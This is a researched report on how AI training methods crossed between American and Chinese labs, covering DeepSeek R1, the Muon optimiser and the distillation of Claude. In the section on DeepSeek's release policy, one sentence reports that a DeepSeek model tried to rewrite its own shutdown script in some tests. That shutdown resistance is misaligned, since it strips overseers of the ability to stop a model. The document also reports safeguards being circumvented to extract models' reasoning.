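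All this took 147,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, or about $294,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. That figure excludes salaries, most of the failed experiments, and the base model, which had cost far more. Training R1-Zero and R1 together used 512 chips for less than 12 days.

DeepSeek published enough for others to follow its method, and it also described what had failed. Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the referees for Nature, said that the company "basically showed its hand", according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. But DeepSeek withheld most of the training data, and it released code for running the model but not for training it.

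### Whether DeepSeek rediscovered the method or copied it

According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, newspapers reported within days of R1's release that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. OpenAI later made a more specific accusation to the House Select Committee on China, whose April 2025 report quoted the company as saying it had found that DeepSeek employees got around safeguards to extract reasoning from OpenAI's models. OpenAI did not publish the records behind this claim.

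Copying answers from ordinary chat models such as GPT-4o could have improved R1's general knowledge or writing. Copying o1's chains of thought could have supplied the reasoning itself, and only that would mean DeepSeek had not rediscovered the method.

DeepSeek partly conceded the first point. It said it had trained the base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI models, from which the base model may have learned indirectly. It denied adding such text on purpose. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the same statement, so it is not an independent check.

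DeepSeek rejected the second point. Its researchers told the Nature referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI models, Scientific American reports. The dates partly support this. DeepSeek says the base model's training data ended in July 2024, two months before o1 came out, so the web pages in that data could have contained step-by-step answers from older OpenAI models, but not from o1.

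DeepSeek also tested the method on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that Alibaba released in August 2024, before anyone outside OpenAI could have collected o1's answers. After about 10,000 training steps, the model solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME, against 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. On the 2025 exam, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach reasoning without a stronger model to copy, although the scores are far below R1's. It is unclear from the description of the test whether DeepSeek ran it before September 2024 or only chose a base model from before then. If it ran the test earlier, it was already pursuing the right approach when OpenAI announced o1.

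Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, another of the referees, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure DeepSeek had not trained R1 on OpenAI's examples, but he thought other groups' replications had shown that the recipe worked well enough without them. Replications can show only that DeepSeek did not need to copy. Neither of DeepSeek's statements covers all of the 200,000 non-reasoning examples, some of which came from its chat model's training data. In 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of large-scale distillation from Claude. The accusation makes OpenAI's suspicion more believable, but it is not evidence about how DeepSeek trained R1.

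Some of the best evidence for rediscovery comes from Moonshot AI, which presented its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day as R1 and reported a score of 77.5% on the 2024 AIME. Like DeepSeek, Moonshot rewarded its model for correct final answers and did not use tree search or step-by-step grading. Its algorithm differed from GRPO but also compared each answer's reward with the average for several answers to the same question. Alibaba had released a weaker reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, in November 2024. The features these models share go back largely to published work, and copying o1's answers would not have revealed the algorithm behind them, though the companies could all have copied from o1 or learned from one another through staff and gossip.

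Independent rediscovery therefore best explains the reasoning method, with some indirect help from OpenAI's older models through the web. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, gave Congress a similar account of Chinese models in general. He testified that distillation is a serious problem but does not fully explain their progress, and that American researchers recognise genuine innovations in Chinese laboratories' papers.

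### How the recipe came back to the United States

American researchers began to reproduce R1 within days. On 24 January 2025 Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, announced TinyZero, which applied the R1-Zero approach to a number puzzle. A model with three billion weights learned to check its own work and try alternatives, for less than $30 of computing time. The puzzle was far easier than the AIME, so TinyZero confirmed that the approach could work but did not confirm R1's scores. Four days later the New York company Hugging Face started Open R1, a public project to rebuild the training data and code that DeepSeek had not released. Tunstall was one of its leaders, so he had firsthand knowledge of the replications but also a stake in them.

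Other groups built directly on DeepSeek's work. A Berkeley team took the smallest model DeepSeek had distilled from R1, trained it further with GRPO and raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 29% to 43%, for about $4,500. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle had published its own method for training on checkable rewards in November 2024, two months before R1. It initially used PPO, then switched to GRPO in February 2025. Microsoft used GRPO for a small reasoning model released that April. Nvidia built Llama-Nemotron Ultra, released the same month, from Meta's open weights, training it on R1's answers and then further with GRPO.

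Training on R1's answers was often easier than running reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's licence allowed it, and R1 showed its full chain of thought, which o1 did not. *DeepSeek-R1* compares the two methods on Qwen2.5-32B, a model from Alibaba. The model solved 47.0% of the 2024 AIME after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and 72.6% when trained instead on the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had made for R1. Small developers could therefore get most of the benefit without running the reinforcement learning.

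Huan Sun, a researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that R1 might have inspired almost all of the research on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025 up to that point. Her remark applies to published work, and outsiders cannot tell whether the secretive American frontier laboratories learned anything from R1. OpenAI did change one policy on 6 February 2025, when it began showing users a more detailed version of its newer o3-mini model's reasoning, though still not the raw text.

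### How much time secrecy gained

OpenAI's secrecy gained it at most four months, counting from o1's announcement, and less for the early version, o1-preview. On 20 November 2024, ten weeks after o1-preview's release, DeepSeek offered a preview of R1 that scored 52.5% on the AIME, compared with 44.6% for o1-preview.

If OpenAI had published its method in September, DeepSeek would still have needed time to prepare questions, write software and train the model. But the final training runs took less than 12 days, and DeepSeek already had a 230-billion-weight model on which the approach worked. Publication might have saved it two or three months, but this is a guess, because nobody outside DeepSeek knows how long it spent on the approaches that failed.

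Secrecy seems to have worked better before OpenAI announced o1. Reuters had reported in November 2023 on an OpenAI project called Q*, a forerunner of o1, but no rival released a comparable model in the next ten months. Once o1 was public, Alibaba, Google, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Anthropic all offered reasoning models by the end of February 2025. Better base models would probably have led some of them to develop reasoning models anyway. Still, the timing suggests that the valuable secret was how well reinforcement learning worked at this scale, and OpenAI could not sell o1 without revealing that.

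As a group, OpenAI's American rivals were no faster or slower than its foreign ones. Anthropic, which could hire engineers from OpenAI far more easily than DeepSeek could, released its first reasoning model five weeks after R1, when the method was already public. OpenAI could control what its own staff published, but not what DeepSeek did. Once several companies have worked out a secret, any one of them can make it public.

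R1 was a favourable case for a follower. The method was simple, its main ingredients were in the open literature, and DeepSeek could use a program to check at once whether an experiment had worked. DeepSeek also had the chips, the staff and a strong base model. A method that depends on hundreds of small choices about data, or whose benefits appear only in very large training runs, could be much harder to rediscover. Such cases are also harder to find, because rivals that fail to rediscover a method publish no model that uses it. The large differences in efficiency between developers suggest that some such secrets exist, so four months is not typical of how long an AI method stays secret.

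## The Muon optimiser: public code and open weights in both directions

Muon is a training method that Keller Jordan, a machine-learning researcher in the United States, and several collaborators published openly in late 2024. OpenAI, by contrast, tried to keep the method behind o1 secret. Within five months of Muon's publication, Moonshot AI in Beijing had made it work on a much larger model and published its own improvements, which American start-ups then drew on. Almost every step left behind public code or a paper, so it is possible to date each one and ask who could have prevented it.

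### How Muon changes a model's weights

An optimiser is the part of the training software that decides how to change a model's weights after each batch of text. For each batch, the software calculates a gradient G, which gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the model's error. Single gradients are noisy, so most optimisers keep a running total called the momentum:

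M_t = μ M_{t−1} + G_t

With μ at 0.95, a common setting, the influence of older gradients fades gradually. AdamW, for years the standard optimiser for large language models, rescales each weight's update separately, whereas Muon treats a whole matrix of weights as one object.

Every matrix can be written as M = UΣVᵀ, which is a rotation, a stretch along several directions and another rotation. The sizes of the stretches are called singular values. Jordan observed that in transformer training, a few directions usually have far larger singular values than the rest, so each update changes the model almost entirely along those few. Muon keeps the directions but makes all the stretches roughly equal, which turns M into the nearby orthogonal matrix O = UVᵀ. The new weights are then W_t = W_{t−1} − ηO_t, where η, the learning rate, sets the step size. Jordan speculated that this helps because the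 neglected directions also matter for learning.

Calculating U and V exactly would take too long. Muon approximates the result with Newton-Schulz iterations, which need only matrix multiplication, the operation that AI chips do fastest. It divides M by its overall size to get a matrix X, then applies this formula five times:

X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X, with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315

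The formula leaves the directions alone and turns each singular value x into ax + bx³ + cx⁵. Suppose the momentum matrix has singular values of 10 and 0.1. Its overall size is √(10² + 0.1²), or almost exactly 10, so the division gives 1 and 0.01. The iterations then produce these values:

| | Original | After division | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
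| Larger value | 10 | 1.000 | 0.701 | 1.114 | 0.721 | 1.090 | 0.696 |
| Smaller value | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.034 | 0.118 | 0.400 | 1.093 | 0.699 |

Five steps make both values about 0.7, so the two directions now have roughly equal influence, although one began with a hundred times as much as the other. An exact calculation would have made both values 1, but Jordan found that results anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.3 did no harm to training.

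### From a public speed contest to Kimi K2

Jordan developed Muon for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as quickly as possible. He posted the algorithm on X on 4 October 2024, and on 15 October Muon set a new record, speeding up training by 35%. The code is free to download and installs with one command. *Muon optimizer*, the project's description, reports that Muon uses training data over 30% more efficiently, for less than 3% extra time.

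Researchers had published many optimisers that supposedly beat AdamW, but most had disappointed, often because their creators had compared them with a badly tuned AdamW. Jordan argued that the contest was stronger evidence, because anyone who could tune AdamW well enough could have taken the record back. Muon stayed in use through the next 12 records, set by seven different people. In a blog post that December, Jordan admitted that he did not know whether Muon would work for models with more than 20 billion weights, or whether developers could spread its calculations efficiently over a large cluster of chips.

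Moonshot was soon working on both questions. Jianlin Su, who later co-wrote the company's paper on Muon, published a blog post about the optimiser before the end of 2024, according to the reference list of *Muon* (2025), a workshop paper. In February 2025, *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) presented Moonlight, a 16-billion-weight model that Moonshot had trained with Muon on 5.7 trillion tokens.

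Moonshot had to change the method to get there. In long runs with the original version, some weights grew so large that the chips' number format could no longer represent them precisely, and Muon's advantage faded. Moonshot added weight decay, a standard feature of AdamW that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. It also found that Muon's updates depended on the shape of the matrix. If the longer side has 1,024 entries, the typical change to a weight is 1/32 of the learning rate, but with 16,384 entries it is only 1/128. Moonshot corrected for this by multiplying each update by 0.2 times the square root of the longer side:

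W_t = W_{t−1} − η(0.2 √max(A, B) O_t + λW_{t−1})

Here A and B are the matrix's dimensions and λ sets the weight decay. Updates to every matrix are now about 0.2 times the learning rate, which is typical of AdamW, so a developer who switches to Muon can keep the settings tuned for AdamW.

The remaining problem was running Muon across a cluster of chips. AdamW updates each weight separately, so developers can divide a matrix among many chips, but Muon needs the whole matrix in one place. Moonshot wrote software that gathers the pieces, calculates the update and discards the parts a chip does not need. It released this code along with Moonlight's weights, including versions from partway through training.

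In tests on models with 0.4 to 1.5 billion weights, Liu and colleagues found that Muon matched AdamW's results with about 52% of the computing power, which is like having almost twice as many chips. They also trained two copies of the 16-billion-weight model on 1.2 trillion tokens each, one with each optimiser. The Muon copy solved 37.2% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, against 29.3% for the AdamW copy, but their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, were almost identical at 60.4% and 60.2%.

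Other studies have measured smaller savings. *Fantastic Optimizers and Where to Find Them* compared carefully tuned optimisers on models of up to 1.2 billion weights and found that Muon and similar methods were 30–40% faster than AdamW, which saves about a quarter of the training steps. The team's published paper put the advantage at only about 10% for the largest of those models. In Moonshot's own fitted curves, Muon's advantage also shrinks slightly as runs grow, although the difference is too small to rely on. However, *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) tested much larger models, with 30 and 72 billion weights, and found that Muon matched or beat AdamW. Muon is probably a real improvement at the frontier, but a saving of half looks optimistic.

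Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025. The model has about a trillion weights, of which it uses 32 billion for any one token, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. Muon had again caused trouble in a trial with a 53-billion-weight model. A transformer calculates scores, called attention logits, that determine how much each token draws on each of the others. In the trial, these scores climbed past 1,000, a level that often makes training unstable. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes a remedy named QK-Clip. The scores come from multiplying two sets of numbers, queries and keys, so whenever the largest score S in some part of the model exceeds 100, QK-Clip multiplies the weights that produce each set by √(100/S). If S is 400, for example, both sets halve and the score falls to 100. Moonshot calls the combination of Muon and QK-Clip MuonClip, and used it to train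 Kimi K2 without any sudden jumps in the error.

### How the improvements came back

American developers were using Moonshot's results by spring 2025. In April, *Dion* (2025), from researchers at Microsoft, estimated that Moonshot's software would do a lot of redundant work on a model as large as Meta's Llama 3 405B, and proposed a related optimiser that needs less computation. In May the San Francisco start-up Essential AI, whose founder Ashish Vaswani was the first author of *Attention Is All You Need*, published *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025). It found that Muon makes better use of data than AdamW at very large batch sizes, which let developers use more chips at once.

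The clearest case of techniques returning to the United States is Trinity Large, a 400-billion-weight open model from the American start-up Arcee AI and two partners. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, report that they trained it with Muon and added a step to control the attention scores, partly because Moonshot had reported that these grow faster under Muon. The step they chose was one that Z.ai had found effective for its model GLM-4.5. They modified Microsoft's Dion code to distribute the work, and took the layout of the model's expert layers from DeepSeek. They rejected Moonshot's rescaling and kept a rule of Jordan's, so they were choosing among published options rather than copying one method in full.

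| Date | Where | What happened | Months since Jordan's first post |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | United States | Jordan posts the algorithm and sets a speed record | 0 |
| February 2025 | China | Moonshot publishes its larger-scale version and code | Under 5 |
| May 2025 | United States | Essential AI publishes its tests | 7 |
| July 2025 | China | Moonshot releases Kimi K2 | 9 |
| February 2026 | United States | Arcee publishes its report on Trinity Large | 16 |
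| April 2026 | China | DeepSeek releases V4 | 18 |
| By July 2026 | United States | Thinking Machines Lab trains Inkling | 21 or less |

Moonshot improved on an American idea in less than five months, and American researchers built on Moonshot's paper in about two. Trinity Large took longer, but a small company also has to find the money and chips for such a training run, so the delay doesn't mean that Americans learned slowly.

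By 2026 Muon had become normal among developers that disclose their methods. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V4 as open models that use it, and adds Inkling, from the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) credits both Jordan and Moonshot. DeepSeek uses Muon for most of the model but omits QK-Clip, because its design allows a simpler way to limit the attention scores. Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses a variant called Per-Head Muon, according to *Kimi K3*, a set of research notes on the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose their optimisers, but Jordan now works at OpenAI, so that company at least has expertise in Muon.

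Shared software has also made Muon easier to adopt. PyTorch, the free software that most AI researchers use, includes Muon and lets the user choose between Jordan's scaling rule and Moonshot's. NVIDIA supports Muon in its own training software and has used Kimi K2 to test the speed. Apte, who works at the American bank JPMorganChase, proposes reducing the weight decay as training proceeds, in a paper that Moonshot and DeepSeek can read too. Apte reports that a model with 932 million weights then reached the same result in about 30% fewer steps.

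Even so, public code did not remove all the work. *Dion3* (2026) attributes Moonshot's success partly to luck. Earlier versions of the standard training software happened to store matrices in a way that suited Muon, and newer versions don't. Kimi K2 also consists mostly of small matrices, so the Newton-Schulz steps take little compute. A laboratory with a different model or newer software could download everything Moonshot published and still need months of engineering.

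### What open weights carry across

Companies that start from open weights can skip most of this work. Cursor, a San Francisco company that makes programming tools, acknowledged in March 2026 that it had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It said Moonshot's original training accounted for about a quarter of the total computing power used to make the finished model. Prime Intellect, one of Arcee's partners on Trinity Large, had built its INTELLECT-2 model on Alibaba's QwQ-32B in 2025.

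A few years earlier, Chinese developers depended more on American weights and designs. Meta offered its first Llama models to researchers in February 2023, and someone leaked the weights within about a week. The Beijing start-up 01.AI adopted Llama's architecture for its Yi models later that year, though it trained the weights itself, and DeepSeek's first language model largely followed the same design. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted a Llama model for intelligence work. Meta's licence forbade military use, but Meta could not take back weights that people had already downloaded. Llama itself keeps track of word order with rotary position embedding, a method developed by Jianlin Su, a Chinese researcher who later helped Moonshot scale up Muon.

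Weights reveal a model's full architecture, because nobody can run the model without knowing it. Anyone can see that Kimi K2 has 61 layers, like DeepSeek-V3, but 384 experts (blocks of the network, only a few of which are used for each token) instead of 256. Weights also contain traces of the optimiser. Liu and colleagues found that Muon left the singular values more evenly spread than AdamW did in over 90% of Moonlight's weight matrices. An outsider might therefore guess that a developer had used something like Muon, but could not tell from the weights what the learning rate and weight decay were, or that QK-Clip had prevented a failure.

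The training data is harder still to reconstruct. For Kimi K2, Moonshot had a language model rewrite high-quality texts in different styles. In one test, an early version of the model answered 28.9% of factual questions correctly after training once on each of ten rewordings of a text, compared with 23.8% after training ten times on the original. Outsiders know this because Moonshot described it in a paper. According to the European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open models are, Moonshot published code for parts of the training process but not all of it.

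Downloaded weights can also be less useful to someone who doesn't know the method used to train them. When Liu and colleagues trained Moonlight further on example conversations, it scored 55.7% on MMLU if they continued with Muon and 50.2% if they switched to AdamW. They also found no benefit from using Muon on a finished Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-7B. A follower has to use Muon from the start of training to get most of the gain.

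### Who could have stopped each step

Jordan could have kept Muon to himself, but the contest worked by sharing code, and he had shown only that Muon sped up the training of small models. The US government had little reason to notice it and little power to restrict it, since export law largely exempts published research. Even if Jordan had kept it secret, others might have found the method. Researchers had tried orthogonal updates in 2015 and 2022, and a slightly simplified version of Shampoo, an optimiser from 2018, is nearly the same as Muon. The 2022 version performed worse than an older method in its own paper's tests, so few people took up the idea. Jordan added a fast way to calculate the update and convincing evidence that it worked.

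Once the code was public, nobody could have kept Moonshot from reading it. The United States had some influence over the next step, training Kimi K2, because that required a large cluster. Moonshot used Nvidia H800s, which the United States had barred from sale to China in October 2023. Either the ban came too late to prevent this run, or it did not stop Moonshot from getting access to the chips.

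Moonshot could have kept its improvements secret, and Beijing could have ordered it to. American developers would still have had Jordan's code, and some would have found the same fixes. Liu and colleagues mention other researchers who added weight decay to Muon or studied the scaling problem at about the same time. QK-Clip might have taken longer to find, since the problem it solves became serious only in larger runs, but DeepSeek and Arcee managed without it. If Moonshot hadn't published, American start-ups would probably have gone through some months of trials and a few failed runs.

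The American government could forbid companies to use Chinese weights, which would affect Cursor. The ban would not affect Muon, because a rule against Chinese models would not cover an equation in PyTorch.

### Why Chinese companies publish, and whether they will go on

Chinese developers have commercial reasons to release open weights. A company with too few chips to serve customers worldwide can let them run the model on their own machines. This also lets customers keep their data in-house if they don't trust a Chinese company with it. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes how DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot compete with OpenAI and Anthropic by offering cheaper models that customers can adapt and host themselves. Free models also bring publicity. Kimi K2's licence, for example, requires very large users to display the model's name in their products. And when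 NVIDIA tunes its software for Kimi K2, Moonshot gets free engineering help.

The drawback of releasing an open model is that other companies can sell access to it and pay its developer little or nothing. This matters more as models get better and cost more to train, so some companies may share less even if Beijing doesn't intervene.

In July 2026 Chinese officials discussed limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models at meetings with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported that analysts were already warning that the rules might soon change because models such as GLM-5.2 had come so close to the frontier. Nine days later Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that countries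 must "encourage open source and openness". Webster points out that the same speech called for AI to remain secure and controllable, and concludes that the government has not decided how to balance openness with security and control.

In October China proposed new export controls on AI, which alarmed foreign companies that rely on its models. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke interpreted the proposal as a sign that Beijing wants the ability to cut off the supply, not that it is about to do so. This seems the most plausible reading so far, because Chinese companies have kept releasing open models and a sudden stop would hurt their business abroad.

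DeepSeek has since set limits of its own. On 3 December 2026 it published a policy under which a model approved for its online service needs separate approval before anyone can download it, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest open model available and with leading closed ones. The comparison with the open model makes sense because a model no better than those already in circulation adds little danger. A week before DeepSeek published the policy, the safety organisation Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and in 12% with them. DeepSeek can run such filters on its own servers but cannot make people who download the weights use them.

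DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights, and the policy is too new to have blocked a release. If the policy or a government order held back the best Chinese models, American start-ups could keep the versions they have, but these would fall behind within months. The start-ups would then have to build on American open models such as Trinity Large or Inkling, or pay for access to a closed one. Chinese methods would still reach American developers as long as the companies kept publishing papers, which they could do without releasing weights.

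## Training on a rival's answers: the distillation of Claude and the response

Anthropic publishes neither the weights of its Claude models nor the details of their training, but it sells access to their answers. A competitor that collects enough of these answers can train its own model to give similar ones. In 2026 Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of distilling Claude in this way. Anthropic and OpenAI made their models harder to copy, and in November people close to Z.ai and Moonshot told Reuters that this was slowing those two Chinese companies down.

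### How a student model learns from a teacher

To distil a model, a developer gives a strong "teacher" model a set of tasks, records its answers and trains a "student" model on them. The student is usually a working language model already, so it can assign a probability to every possible next token. Training changes its weights to reduce the quantity

L = −[ln p(y_1) + ln p(y_2) + … + ln p(y_n)]

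Here y_1 to y_n are the tokens of the teacher's answer, and p(y_i) is the probability the student assigns to token i, given the task and the tokens before it. Suppose the teacher solves a programming problem by first sorting a list, and the student assigns the token "sort" a probability of 10%. That token adds −ln 0.1, or about 2.3, to L. If training raises the probability to 80%, the token adds only 0.22. After training on many thousands of solutions, the student tends to approach similar problems as the teacher would.

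A company that distils its own model can use the teacher's internal probabilities as well as its answers, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The student might learn, for example, that the teacher gave "sort" a 60% probability as the next token, "filter" 30% and "count" 10%. An outsider sees only the token the teacher wrote, so usually needs more answers to learn as much.

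Chinese researchers have described such work openly. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, draws on a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In one paper, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, which had come out two months earlier. They translated these with a cheaper OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this appeals to developers who are short of computing power because they can put a difficult question to the American model once and reuse the answer indefinitely.

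The 10,750 examples could show Qwen how o1 answers certain questions, but not how OpenAI had trained o1 to answer them, because the answers do not include OpenAI's rewards, training data or failed experiments. A developer that wants to go beyond its teacher model needs its own method, or must wait for a better teacher and collect answers again. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle innovation and leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

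A teacher model can also help with reinforcement learning, which needs many tasks and a way to score the student model's attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes companies using Claude to write tasks and to score attempts. The student then learns from its own attempts instead of imitating Claude's answers.

Reasoning steps are especially valuable because they show the student how to reach an answer. DeepSeek had found that an Alibaba model gained far more from training on examples from DeepSeek's R1 than from reinforcement learning alone. Anthropic, like OpenAI, therefore tries to keep its models' raw reasoning from customers. Training on reasoning may also give the student skills that the distiller did not seek. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's own research, distilled models could help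 with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the collected answers contained little about those subjects, and that the teacher's safeguards did not carry over.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in an April 2026 memo that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). But he wrote that the copies lack the originals' full capabilities (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026).

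### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. An exchange is one request and the model's response. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and the companies used these accounts to get around that restriction.

The three companies wanted different things from Claude. DeepSeek sought its reasoning on many kinds of task and used it to grade answers. DeepSeek also asked for inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid censored topics. Moonshot concentrated on coding, data analysis, computer vision and agentic work, in which a model uses tools such as a web browser to carry out a task with many steps. MiniMax, which accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, concentrated on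 agentic coding and tool use.

The same month, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China in a memo that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' answers automatically for distillation, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. Google reported a campaign that had sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, according to Lawfare.

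Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter of 10 June to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren. According to a report carried by Euronext, Anthropic said that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude. The capabilities targeted included agentic reasoning, software engineering and long tasks. In September, Anthropic published higher counts and accused more companies.

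| Disclosed in 2026 | Company | Period counted | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 | |
| February | Moonshot | Not given | Over 3.4 million | |
| February | MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million | |
| June | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | 640,000 |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
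| September | Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| September | Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

These counts come from the accuser. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, put the February and June figures together at about 45 million exchanges in its October report, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. The report cautioned that the figures were the provider's allegations and that nobody had independently verified them. The two Alibaba counts overlap in May and early June, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The totals are also a poor guide to who was most active, because DeepSeek's daily average in July was more than three times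 Moonshot's.

An exchange is not the same as a training example. According to Anthropic, Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected, and a model working on a single programming task may need dozens of them. Even so, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges are almost 190 times the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to pass R1's abilities to smaller models. Alibaba also used Claude to help research model architecture and build reinforcement learning environments. This is closer to employing an engineer than to distillation, and could help Alibaba improve its methods.

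Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek also secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, returned its answers as their own models' work, and kept exchanges for training. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Real customers' requests are useful training material because they show what people want a model to do.

Anthropic said it was highly confident in its attributions. In February it said that it had used technical records to identify specific researchers at DeepSeek, that such records matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that other companies had seen some of the same actors. This is stronger evidence than models sounding alike, but Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and wants the government to act against them.

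### How the companies and Beijing replied

The accused companies have said very little. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the June letter. When American agencies accused six companies in September, none responded to press inquiries, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

Instead, the Chinese government answered on 27 July, after American officials had threatened sanctions over Moonshot's Kimi K3. A spokesperson said that the accusations had no evidence or legal basis. In the translated *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (Chinese Ministry of Commerce, 2026), the spokesperson also argued that the Americans were ignoring how soon Chinese models had come out after American ones. A short interval would be evidence against distillation if collecting answers took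 a long time, but Anthropic reports that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The spokesperson also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Some have; Nvidia, for example, trained a model on R1's answers. DeepSeek's licence permitted this, whereas Anthropic forbids customers to train competing models without its permission, and OpenAI's terms have similar restrictions. The ministry stated China's position in September, calling distillation "a normal technical and commercial issue", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

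Some Western observers also had little sympathy for Anthropic. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes commentators who brought up the company's own use of other people's work. Authors had accused Anthropic of downloading pirated books to train its models, and it settled their lawsuit for $1.5 billion in 2025. That history weakens its moral complaint, but has no bearing on whether the Chinese companies copied Claude or how much they gained.

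American law also gives Anthropic limited help. Distillation is not in itself illegal, and in June export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale, according to Osmonbekov (2026). Just Security adds that it is unsettled whether a model's answers can be trade secrets, and that prosecutors would struggle to enforce charges against people in China. The article proposes first adding the companies to the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to listed organisations, then imposing financial sanctions if they do not stop. But the United States put Z.ai on that list in January 2025, and if Anthropic is right, Z.ai was distilling Claude on a large scale 17 months later.

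### Whether distillation explains the narrowing gap

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The timing offers some support to both. SCSP's approximate scores, taken from a chart of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, show the gap between the best American and Chinese models falling from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. The American agencies date the large distillation campaigns only from late 2024, so these can hardly explain most of that fall, though smaller or unnoticed efforts may have contributed. The gap then grew to about 9 points by November 2025, while several of the campaigns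 were under way. It was down to 5 points when SCSP compared Kimi K3 with Claude Fable 5 in 2026, after the number of exchanges had risen sharply.

As SCSP notes, convergence does not prove that distillation caused it. Chinese developers might have done equally well without Claude's answers, or might have fallen much further behind.

The most direct test would be to train the same student model twice, once with the American answers and once without. Chinese companies could do this and may already have, but they have not published such a comparison. With Anthropic's permission, American researchers could try it using an open-weight Chinese model and Claude's answers. Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can bring significant gains in coding, reasoning and agentic work, with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected. Claude's answers therefore probably made a real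 contribution to the Chinese models. The size of the gain still depends on the student, because a model nearly as good as its teacher has less to learn from it than a weak one.

Outsiders could also compare different skills. If distillation is the main cause, Chinese models should come closest to American ones in the skills their developers targeted. Moonshot had targeted coding, and its Kimi K3 beat the leading American models at front-end coding but did much worse in a simulated attack on a company network. This fits the prediction, but it's weak evidence, because a developer's own reinforcement learning also works best on coding, where a program can check the answers.

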